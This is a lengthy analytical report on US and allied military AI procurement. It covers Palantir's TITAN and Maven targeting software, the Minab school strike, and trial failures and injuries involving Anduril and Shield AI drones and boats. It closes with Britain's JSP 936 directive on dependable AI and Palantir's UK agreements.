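Palantir beat RTX, an older arms company, to the TITAN contract in 2024 and received $178.4 million to build ten prototypes. On 1 September 2026 the Army ordered eight production stations for delivery over 18 months (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). Palantir receives $127 million of the award, and Anduril receives $65 million to build the rugged vehicle-mounted systems, including their power and cooling. Four stations will be the "advanced" version, mounted on a medium-sized truck, and four will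 be the "basic" version for lighter vehicles. The order works out at $24 million per station, compared with about $18 million per prototype, but the two awards may cover different amounts of equipment and support.

Colonel Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager, credited four years of feedback from soldiers who had used the prototypes. That feedback is good evidence on whether analysts can work the screens in a moving vehicle, but weaker evidence on accuracy, because an analyst can't easily notice a target that the software missed.

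Major Dell Barnes, a product manager, told reporters that there would always be "a human on the loop". Lawrence explains that the phrase means a system can run by itself within set limits while an analyst can intervene. But Barnes also said that the analyst would approve every target before it went to the artillery, and that a commander would then decide whether to attack. The two descriptions imply different designs, which the military safety standard rates differently in weapon software. One sentence in a TITAN contract could specify which design is required.

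At the Army's summer exercise in the Mojave Desert, TITAN stations passed targets to other units through Anduril's Lattice, so a wrong label from Palantir's software could reach a commander through Anduril's. When reporters asked Lipscomb what needed improvement, he spoke of changing the culture so that soldiers say "we now accept, and we're going to process this through". Soldiers won't make full use of a good tool if they distrust it, but the Army would also need to teach them when to reject a recommendation. Lipscomb didn't say how it would do that.

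### Maven's contracts and customers

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over soon afterwards. It was one of several suppliers in the early years, when another contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped companies as needs changed. Probasco found that a broad research contract from the Army Research Laboratory supplied 70 per cent of the money. The 18th Airborne Corps set new goals every 90 days, sometimes had several companies attempt the same task, and tried the results in exercises. A separate company, MORSE, ran continuous tests. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general praised how the office managed its contracts but asked it to document its methods better.

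The first large contract for the Smart System came in May 2024. The five-year contract had a ceiling of $480 million and opened the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

Maven started under the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, built the recognition models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office, now under Stanley, paid for the licences. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI office to take over the whole Maven Smart System. All its contracts are to move to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System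 transition* (2026).

The same memo designated Maven a programme of record and gave officials until the end of September to complete the change. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as an order, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced since then that it met the deadline. According to Palantir, the geospatial agency's part of Project Maven had already become a separate programme of record in 2023. The Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related battle-management platform for fiscal 2027.

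Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. He also allowed the research under secretary's office to change the timetable if any transition task would harm delivery of Maven to the forces, so officials could postpone testing if it slowed deployment. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, the researcher who studied Scarlet Dragon, says Maven succeeded partly because it had "very little structure". She worried that formal status might squash innovation, but she also thought Congress would want more oversight.

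Maven's ownership is unclear. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, calls it government-owned software that Palantir developed, but Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both could be partly right if the government owns some models and data while Palantir owns the platform. Ownership affects who can inspect the code, keep an old version for an investigation or refuse an update.

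The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Since 1 October a new licence has allowed every Marine Corps command to use Maven on any suitable network. The previous licence covered only certain units and one secret network.

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought Maven Smart System NATO for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. It said the purchase took six months from stating the requirement, one of the fastest in its history, but did not publish the price. Some allies had already tried Maven at a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Weeks (2026) reported in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* that Poland signed its own five-year contract for about $300 million on 27 November 2026. Pentagon directives don't bind NATO or Poland, so both have to write their own rules for testing the software and approving targets.

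### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and Probasco classifies Maven as a "decision-support system". On that reading, the three senior officials who review autonomous weapons have no reason to examine it. Commanders still have legal duties before any attack, and the Pentagon's testing manual covers the models that draw yellow boxes but not Maven's language assistants.

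The argument for treating the whole chain as a weapon is that the error can occur before the missile is launched. If software proposes the wrong building and an officer accepts it, an accurate missile will hit the wrong building, and a review of the missile alone would find nothing wrong. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a version of this argument about the school in Iran. It accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI carried it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. The officer's approval also provides less protection if everything the officer knows about the building comes from the software's display.

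There is also a good case against a broad definition. Marines use Maven to file routine situation reports, and other staff use it to see where friendly units are. If helping to choose a target makes software a weapon, a map or an email program could be one too. Senior review would also suit Maven poorly because its developers worked in 90-day cycles, so officials would either delay useful corrections or approve updates they had no time to read. And an officer who accepted a bad target might blame the officials who had approved the software.

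A narrower rule could cover only the functions that nominate targets, rank them or match them with weapons. An office would have to test those functions and show that people can catch their mistakes, even if top officials never reviewed them. A former senior defence official made a similar distinction to DefenseScoop, between software that proposes targets for human review and a command platform that does "targeting off of it". Maven may already be such a platform, because CSIS reports that a user can order a strike from the same screen.

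### Published figures on accuracy, speed and staff

The main public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Bloomberg reported that year that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that it did worse outside deserts. The models have probably improved since then, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published newer figures. The 2024 figures also don't separate missed targets from false alarms.

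The best-known staffing figure for Maven comes from 18th Airborne Corps exercises that moved from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000 that was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. Such exercises can measure how quickly a team works, but they contain few of the schools, clinics and misleading records that make real targets difficult.

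Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both accepted and rejected targets. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check every target. That may be enough to confirm that a vehicle on an empty road is a tank, but hardly enough to find out whether a building has changed use.

The wartime figures come from officials and measure the number of attacks, without showing whether the targeting decisions were correct. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as was possible before the software, according to CSIS. Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in Klare (2026),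 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The strike totals don't show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have prepared many of them weeks or years earlier.

CSIS also states that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The published evidence supports the claim about speed much better than the one about judgment. To test the claim about judgment, the Pentagon would have to count how many of the 13,000 targets were misidentified.

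### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, 123 of them children, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости (2026), which was reporting on a Bloomberg investigation. Other counts put the death toll above 170. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported.

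The school building had once been part of a military site, and a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed it as one. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. This account comes from Bloomberg's investigation in September 2026, as reported in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). CNN's sources said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

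Maven's part in the strike remains disputed. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target. Officials have not answered publicly. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* argues that the available evidence points to outdated data and the wider targeting process, and that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role. A report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the mistake to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

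Bloomberg found that some Central Command staff had relied on Maven too heavily, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence. If both accounts are right, some staff thought Maven was performing a check that Palantir had never promised. A written contract requirement could have settled this in advance by requiring either that Palantir build the check or that users be told it did not exist.

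The investigators reportedly blamed people and organisation as well as software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, cites Bloomberg's report that staff cuts also contributed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument would hold whichever program had displayed the intelligence.

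### What an approval is worth

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said his forces used several advanced AI tools to help pick targets but that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News. Human approval may well have been in place at Minab, but the school was still hit.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. In the usual example, an analyst accepts a yellow box without looking closely. The reported failure at Central Command was harder to notice because Maven gave no warning about the building, and staff seem to have taken this to mean that the record was sound. Working more slowly might not have helped, because an officer who believed the software had checked the date might have spent ten minutes on other questions.

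Stanley explained the origin of Project Maven by describing people who watch video all day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." This is a good reason to automate the search. But an analyst who approves boxes for 16 hours will get tired too, and has less to stay alert for when the boxes are usually right.

There is also evidence that users can stay sceptical. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. These soldiers had helped build the system over several years, often with a company engineer beside them. Many of the 50,000 users who joined in 2026 can't have had the same experience. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it wasn't a programme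 of record, so its new status as one could help.

The Pentagon could measure whether analysts check targets before approving them. If 60 per cent of boxes were correct, attentive analysts would reject about 40 per cent, and a unit that rejected 2 per cent would clearly not be looking. Trainers could also insert known mistakes into an exercise, such as a school with an old military label, and count how many reached the approval stage. The same exercise could test design changes, such as displaying the age of the newest image beside Maven's approval button, or blocking a target from advancing until someone had confirmed old information. A fixed age limit would sometimes delay an attack on a bunker that has been there for 20 years, but a quick look at a new image would usually resolve that.

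### Records and permissions

Investigating a mistaken strike requires the same kind of log as investigating a wrong artillery mission, plus the date of each image that officers relied on. Maven is well suited to keeping such a log because so much of the work happens in it. It can already store damage assessments, and it passes requests to the chain of command.

Public sources describe who can access Maven in more detail than what it records. Maven can limit what people see by role and clearance, and the Marine Corps gives its members accounts only on networks they already have permission to use. But neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published what Maven logs when someone accepts a label, how long it keeps the entry, or whether investigators can recreate what was on the screen. Palantir advertises audit logs, but an early version of the Army's command network kept no record of users' actions,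 so the logs may not be switched on everywhere.

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, says the armed forces are responsible for how Maven is used, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. That is reasonable for the decision to attack, which no commander should hand to a supplier. It is less convincing for the design of the interface and workflow, of which Palantir is the main supplier. The company has noticed the concern, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how it now presents itself with a new focus on civilian protection.

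When DefenseScoop asked about Maven in the spring, Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's September account still relied on officials' descriptions of an internal review that the Pentagon had not released. If Maven kept complete logs of how the building was added to the target list, the Pentagon could already tell Congress who approved the entry and what the screen showed at the time.

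## Failed trials and accidents

Products from Anduril and Shield AI have failed in trials, exercises and combat since 2022, and the propeller of a Shield AI drone has badly injured two naval personnel. Only some of the known faults were in decision-making software, while others came from a loose nail, a faulty rotor, Russian jamming or a misplaced hand. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists, leaked records and the companies' replies.

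| Date | Product | What happened | Apparent kind of fault | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Anduril's Ghost and Altius drones | Struggled in Ukraine | Electronic warfare | Redesign, then further orders |
| April 2024 | Shield AI's V-BAT | Propeller cut an American sailor's fingers | Handling and design | Delayed other sales |
| January 2025 | Ghost X | Spun and crashed near soldiers | Mechanical | None reported |
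| May 2025 | Drone boats running Lattice | Rejected inputs and idled | Software | None reported |
| July 2025 | V-BAT | Failed to detect a light aircraft | Autonomy | None reported |
| August 2025 | Anduril's Fury jet | Engine damage on the ground | Mechanical | None reported |
| August 2025 | Anduril interceptor | Crashed and started a fire | Not published | None reported |
| November 2025 | Altius | Two crashes in Air Force tests | Not published | New purchase announced the same day |
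| May 2026 | V-BAT | Propeller cut a Romanian official's fingers | Disputed | Contract continued |

### The drone boats that stopped

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. This account comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Far fewer than 30 may have failed, since The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the Journal's figure as "over a dozen".

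Four sailors recorded the failure in a routine follow-up report. They complained of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril as the contractor. They wanted the software configuration corrected and vetted immediately, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" otherwise. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Both accounts could be true, because a careful crew can safely tow in boats whose software is unsafe.

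Anduril blamed a software fault and said engineers had fixed it before testing resumed, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company also said that such events bring together systems built on different assumptions. The fault may therefore have been in the connection between Lattice and the boats' own controls rather than in how Lattice chose a route.

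An autonomous boat should sometimes reject a command, which may be garbled, come from someone without authority or steer the boat into a pier. The boat then needs a safe fallback. Stopping is the simplest and is often good enough on an empty range, but it is riskier among other vessels because an idling boat drifts. A one-knot current would carry it nearly 15 kilometres in eight hours.

Two months later, in another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and a second hit its side and vaulted over the deck, Reuters reported. Those boats came from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea, so the collision is not evidence about the quality of Lattice. In a separate accident, a vessel on a tow line suddenly accelerated and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. According to Marine Link, a source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human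 error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

A better fallback than idling would depend on which systems still work. If the boat still has a position fix, it can hold station or move slowly to an agreed waiting area. It should report to the operator which command it rejected and why, show its lights and broadcast its position. It should also accept basic steering and stop commands over a separate channel. Before anyone attaches a tow line, the crew needs a physical switch that cuts the engine, in case the boat suddenly executes an old command.

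A hazard analysis of the connected systems should have covered this failure before the launch, though the contract would have had to require one. A simpler precaution would have been to launch two boats with the final software configuration before the rest, since a fault in a shared configuration can stop every boat at once. The trial revealed the fault only after sailors and other vessels had been put at risk.

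The Navy has continued to use Lattice on drone boats. During the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, it used boats running the software to strike the USS Peleliu, a retired warship, according to Sandboxx. The boats were GARCs, which the U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) describes as experimental and bought through rapid procurement. The strike shows that the software could direct an attack in that exercise, but not how the boats would have behaved if they had rejected a command.

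### A nail, a fire and three falling drones

In August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury, its entry in the Air Force's wingman programme, before a planned test flight in California. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* attributes the damage to a nail that engineers discovered after running the engine on the ground. Jet engines suck in loose objects, so ground crews normally search the area and the air intake before starting one, but here they either didn't search or missed the nail. Better autonomy software would not have prevented the damage. The jet first flew in October.

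The same month, an Anduril interceptor crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, dismissed the fire, saying that it covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site and that the Marine base at Camp Pendleton has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). The percentage can't be right, because it would make the site about 11 million acres, roughly a sixth of Oregon. If he meant 0.02 per cent, the site would cover a more believable 110,000 acres.

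His comparison with Camp Pendleton is fairer, since weapons do start fires on ranges. But it doesn't explain the crash, and without knowing the cause, outsiders can't tell whether the autonomy failed. A drone that falls on dry ground in August can predictably start a fire, so a safety plan should have included a fire crew and a limit on flying in dry weather. The published accounts don't show whether it did. A buyer would need similar plans for a base, because even a successful interception drops wreckage.

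Two Anduril Altius drones crashed in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 2025. The first, released from an Air Force aircraft to see whether it could fly and conduct surveillance, nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. The second spiralled down in a separate test. An Air Force test summary recorded both crashes, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Neither the Air Force nor Anduril has published a cause.

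On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced a purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million, under a contract for "testing, training and supportability". Officials must have negotiated it earlier, so they didn't simply ignore the crashes, but the timing suggests that the purchase didn't depend on the demonstration. The Pentagon could have made the result matter by making delivery conditional on a successful repeat.

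Anduril's Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at an Army exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. An Army spokesperson praised the drone's performance in cold, heat and high mountains but said its power management needed improvement in extreme cold. A bench test or an inspection should have caught a rotor fault before the drone flew near soldiers.

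### Jamming in Ukraine

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022, and about 100 Altius drones in 2023, according to Reuters. Complaints about the Ghost are better documented than those about the Altius. Four people told Reuters that the first Ghost model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. A person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt a flight plan.

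WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* (March 2026) reports that the Altius also struggled with terrain and jamming. In the blog post that Chomsky quotes, Anduril acknowledged that both drones had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent. That range seems to describe drones in Ukraine generally rather than a measured hit rate for the Altius.

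But Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws, so neither the complaints nor Luckey's claim can be checked against combat records.

Jamming tests a drone's autonomy because a drone that loses satellite navigation needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map. Without one, the drone never reaches its target, so even perfect target recognition is useless. Trials against Russian-style jammers should have exposed this weakness before delivery, but the Pentagon's directive doesn't bind Ukraine, and wartime aid leaves little time for trials.

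Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, said "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. The company redesigned the Ghost with help from Ukrainian users and delivered the Ghost X in December 2023. It says the newer drone has met performance standards in Ukraine and in American jamming tests. Another buyer, a British-led fund, ordered more Altius drones for Ukraine in March 2025, and Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them.

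### Two hands in a propeller

The V-BAT's propeller is close to the deck when the drone lands on its tail. During a US Navy demonstration in April 2024, a service member approached the drone as it landed and caught his fingers in the spinning blades, according to CFO Dive. The blades partially severed three of them.

Shield AI fitted new landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. It also changed the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land, according to DroneXL (2026). Live in the Future's *Shield AI's Drones Crash at 170× the Pentagon's Own UAS Rate* says that the Navy grounded its V-BATs for two weeks and that Navy investigators found the company's preflight briefing lacked sufficient emergency procedures. The analysis is unsigned and gets some details of the later accident wrong.

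The injury probably counts as "critical" under the military safety standard, which ranks design changes above warnings. By that ranking, Shield AI's best change was making the helper unnecessary, and its weakest was adding warning stickers. An operator's stop button would hardly have helped, because the blades cut faster than anyone can react.

The accident cost the company sales. Its co-founder Ryan Tseng told Forbes that many customers had delayed decisions, and the company missed its financial targets for 2024 and 2025. Its finance chief, Kingsley Afemikhe, denied that the company had neglected safety and said it had since passed two government safety audits.

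The US Coast Guard signed a fixed-price contract worth up to $198 million for V-BAT surveillance services in June 2024, two months after the injury. In 2025 the drone met every main requirement in four days of operational tests aboard a Coast Guard cutter, clearing the way for full deployment, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI's New V-BAT Passes Operational Evaluation with USC* (2025). Four days are too few to reveal rare accidents, but the Coast Guard did require the drone to meet set standards at sea before full deployment.

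On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller caught a Romanian Navy official's hand during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas, severing two of her fingers and fracturing a third. Her condition worsened after two operations in New Orleans, and she was still in a military hospital in Maryland on 25 May, according to Jeans's Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*.

Shield AI said the incident resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but didn't identify the violation. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault. Its $30 million agreement for V-BATs stayed in force.

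The company had used a similar defence before. eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers* quotes co-founder Brandon Tseng's claim of "no injuries when following trained procedures". That claim would hold after any accident if the company treated every injury as proof that someone broke procedure. People on a moving deck make mistakes, and a buyer could require a guard around the blades or an automatic cut-off when someone comes near. The public accounts don't explain why the official's hand was near a drone that no longer needed help to launch or land.

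### Fifty crashes or ten

Shield AI manages a fleet of about 200 upgraded V-BATs for testing and training. Crashes destroyed more than 50 of them in the 18 months before June 2026, two people with knowledge of the matter told Jeans. At about $1 million each, that is a loss of roughly $50 million. One crash started a Texas grass fire that burned more than 40 acres. In February 2026 the company announced it was pausing flights for several weeks to investigate a series of crashes.

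Shield AI didn't comment on the losses in its own fleet. It said its customers had experienced only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone. The two counts cover different aircraft, so they don't contradict each other. A test fleet should also crash more often than customers' drones, because its crews try new software and fly the drone closer to its limits.

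A buyer cannot calculate an accident rate from either count. Shield AI reports 18,000 flight hours, but that total goes back to 2019, before the upgrade. To compare the V-BAT with a rival, a government would need the hours flown by each version, a complete list of crashes, and the same definition of a mishap for both fleets.

The clearest autonomy fault came in July 2025, when Shield AI was testing the V-BAT's ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew near it in a Cessna, with the young son of one of them aboard. The drone failed to detect the Cessna, and the employees had to steer away to avoid a possible collision, according to two people with knowledge of the incident. A child should not have been aboard any such test. Testers can reduce the risk by flying the aircraft at different heights, so that they miss each other even if detection fails, or by starting with a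 simulated aircraft.

In a whistleblower complaint filed in May 2026, Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleged that the company had told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He also alleged that the company had falsified or removed data in mishap reports and used the revised data to win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and several foreign governments. Miller says Shield AI fired him for raising safety concerns. The company says his claims lack merit, and no court has ruled on them.

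A flight log that stores every command with its source could quickly settle the Greek allegation by showing whether Hivemind or a pilot was flying. The Pentagon's test office wants to rely more on contractors' data, but mishap reports that a company writes and reviews by itself are weak evidence. A contract could require the drone to send the buyer a copy of its raw log after each flight, before anyone at the company can edit it.

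### Whether early failure helps

Anduril defends its failures as part of how it develops its products. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote after the November 2025 reports, comparing a bad test to a SpaceX Starship blowing up at launch. It says more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, argues that an explosion is better on a test range than on a battlefield, and that testing to failure helped America build better weapons than the Soviet Union did. A Semafor columnist thought the company was "doing very well" if test failures were the worst criticism of it.

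Tolerating failure makes sense on a test range. Engineers who never see a drone fail don't know its limits, and if a programme punishes every crash, its staff will test timidly and hide results. Anduril paused one Altius demonstration after a software fault at another site made a launch tube recoil dangerously. The company says the drone flew successfully two days later.

One former worker told WIRED that Anduril sometimes tested the Altius again before engineers had processed the data from the previous test, so they couldn't "even learn from the test or take a breath". Anduril said WIRED's questions contained inaccurate or misleading claims but declined to address them individually.

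WIRED also reported that a young engineer burned his hand on a rocket-motor igniter at Anduril's Mississippi plant after his team had skipped a job safety analysis. Later, emergency stop buttons failed on a machine there while a hardening chemical leaked. Neither accident involved autonomy. A rocket motor exploded at the company's Mississippi test site in summer 2026. *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026) reports that Anduril called the explosion routine, which may be true for a motor on a test stand.

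A drone failure is more dangerous for a military unit in combat than for a test crew. On a range, people expect crashes, keep their distance and have engineers beside them. A Ukrainian unit that sends a Ghost drone to look for artillery may move its soldiers based on what the drone reports. If jamming brings the drone down, the unit loses that information when it needs it, and perhaps also reveals its position. Anduril can improve the next version, but the soldiers will already have suffered the consequences of the failure.

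The boat trial, the Ghost X exercise and both V-BAT injuries took place in tests, demonstrations or training, but ordinary service members stood close to equipment that wasn't ready for use around them. Such a trial can still be worth running, provided the buyer has already seen the drone stop safely on an empty range.

Anduril also cites the view that an 85 per cent solution today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. Accepting a drone with 85 per cent of the desired range is sensible, but accepting one that lands safely only 85 per cent of the time is alarming. A contract can accept lower performance at first while setting fixed limits on injuries, collisions and failed stop commands.

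The Pentagon now faces a similar choice about Shield AI's X-BAT, a larger jet that the company expects to cost about $30 million. *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (Williams, 2026) reported in October that the Navy was contributing $150 million to its development. A 2025 company presentation indicated that the jet would use the same flight controls as the V-BAT. The causes of most V-BAT crashes aren't public, so those controls may have had little to do with them. When Jeans asked whether the shared technology worried the Pentagon, a spokesperson cited its mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale".

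## British and Australian purchases

The British Ministry of Defence licenses data software from Palantir, and the Australian navy is buying an uncrewed submarine called Ghost Shark from Anduril. Both companies also sell to the Pentagon. Britain's published directive on military AI covers planning and targeting software as well as weapons. Ghost Shark has to work out of contact for long periods, which makes it harder to override than any of the American drones.

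### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all defence projects that include AI. Its examples range from object recognition in surveillance to tools that propose courses of action to commanders. It covers software that isn't part of a weapon, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out, as well as large language models and reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's AI testing manual excludes for now.

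The document separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", and a project that can't comply with a compulsory rule may depart from it after assessing the extra risk.

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. One of the ministry's main branches, such as the Army, can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks need approval from the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases from a minister.

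The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose an interceptor could hit a helicopter, but its designers add a zone it can't fire into. The project can rate the risk as moderate by assuming the zone works, so a less senior official could approve the interceptor before anyone has tested the zone. Rating the risk both with and without the safeguard would show that official how much the rating depends on it.

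Every branch of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and by 2025 each major one had done so, according to the UK Defence Journal. Each branch's board sends the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of assurance, which must be supported by evidence that others can audit. When a system moves from development into use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. If the AI comes from abroad, as Palantir's and Anduril's mostly does, the officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

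### The evidence and the safety case

A project has to define the conditions in which its AI is meant to work, such as the weather, the terrain and the kinds of target. It must analyse the hazards and show that the AI performs acceptably across those conditions and behaves safely outside them. Developers must keep the training, testing and final verification data apart, and a separate team uses the verification data. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Ministry of Defence must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

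Where AI replaces a person or an older system, a project team may argue that the risk is no greater than before. The 2024 figures for Maven, Palantir's American targeting software, would have made that hard to argue about recognition alone, because human analysts were much better at it. The team would have had to show that the analysts checking Maven's labels caught enough of its mistakes.

Some of this evidence goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a base interceptor, the main claim might be that it won't endanger helicopters using the landing pad. The supporting claims could be that the software rarely mistakes a helicopter for a drone, that the launcher can't fire towards the pad and that a guard can recall a wrong shot in time. Test results, an inspection of the launcher and timed trials with guards would support these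 claims.

Setting the argument out this way helps a reviewer find weak points they would miss in separate test reports. For example, if the guard and the software use the same camera to assess targets, fog could make both protections fail at once.

JSP 936 requires teams to obtain much of the evidence from suppliers. A company selling AI for a safety-related use must show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety argument. If it builds on other companies' software, it must explain why the result can still be trusted. JSP 936 also requires a record of where all the training and test data came from. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre further indicates what evidence suppliers are expected to provide.

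But JSP 936 only recommends that contracts cover access to data, algorithms and models throughout a product's life. A team that doesn't negotiate this access could be unable to retest a model after an update. The ministry acknowledges that its own staff may have to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence, which is difficult without access to the model.

### What human control means

Britain's standard for human oversight is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". For every agreed use, project teams must describe where people are involved and who is accountable, and must review this when the use changes. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is similarly flexible, but Britain has kept the word "control", which the Pentagon removed from parts of its directive in 2023.

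Under JSP 936, a system may choose its own course of action within limits of place, time or function that people have set, so neither phrase means that a person approves every action. The document sets no maximum time for a stop command to take effect. Its main practical benefit is that a project must write down where a person can intervene, so testers can check whether the person really can.

The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page accompanying a set of discussion cards on military AI ethics. Outsiders can therefore read which official approves a severe risk, but not how a risk is judged severe.

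### The Palantir agreements

The ministry signed its first enterprise agreement with Palantir in 2022. It negotiated the three-year, £75.2 million agreement without advertising the opportunity, according to a contract record (Ministry of Defence, 2023).

On 18 September 2025 the UK Government and Palantir announced a wider partnership. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make London its European defence headquarters, and the two sides would identify defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. Some of that work would support the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, according to the UK Government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*.

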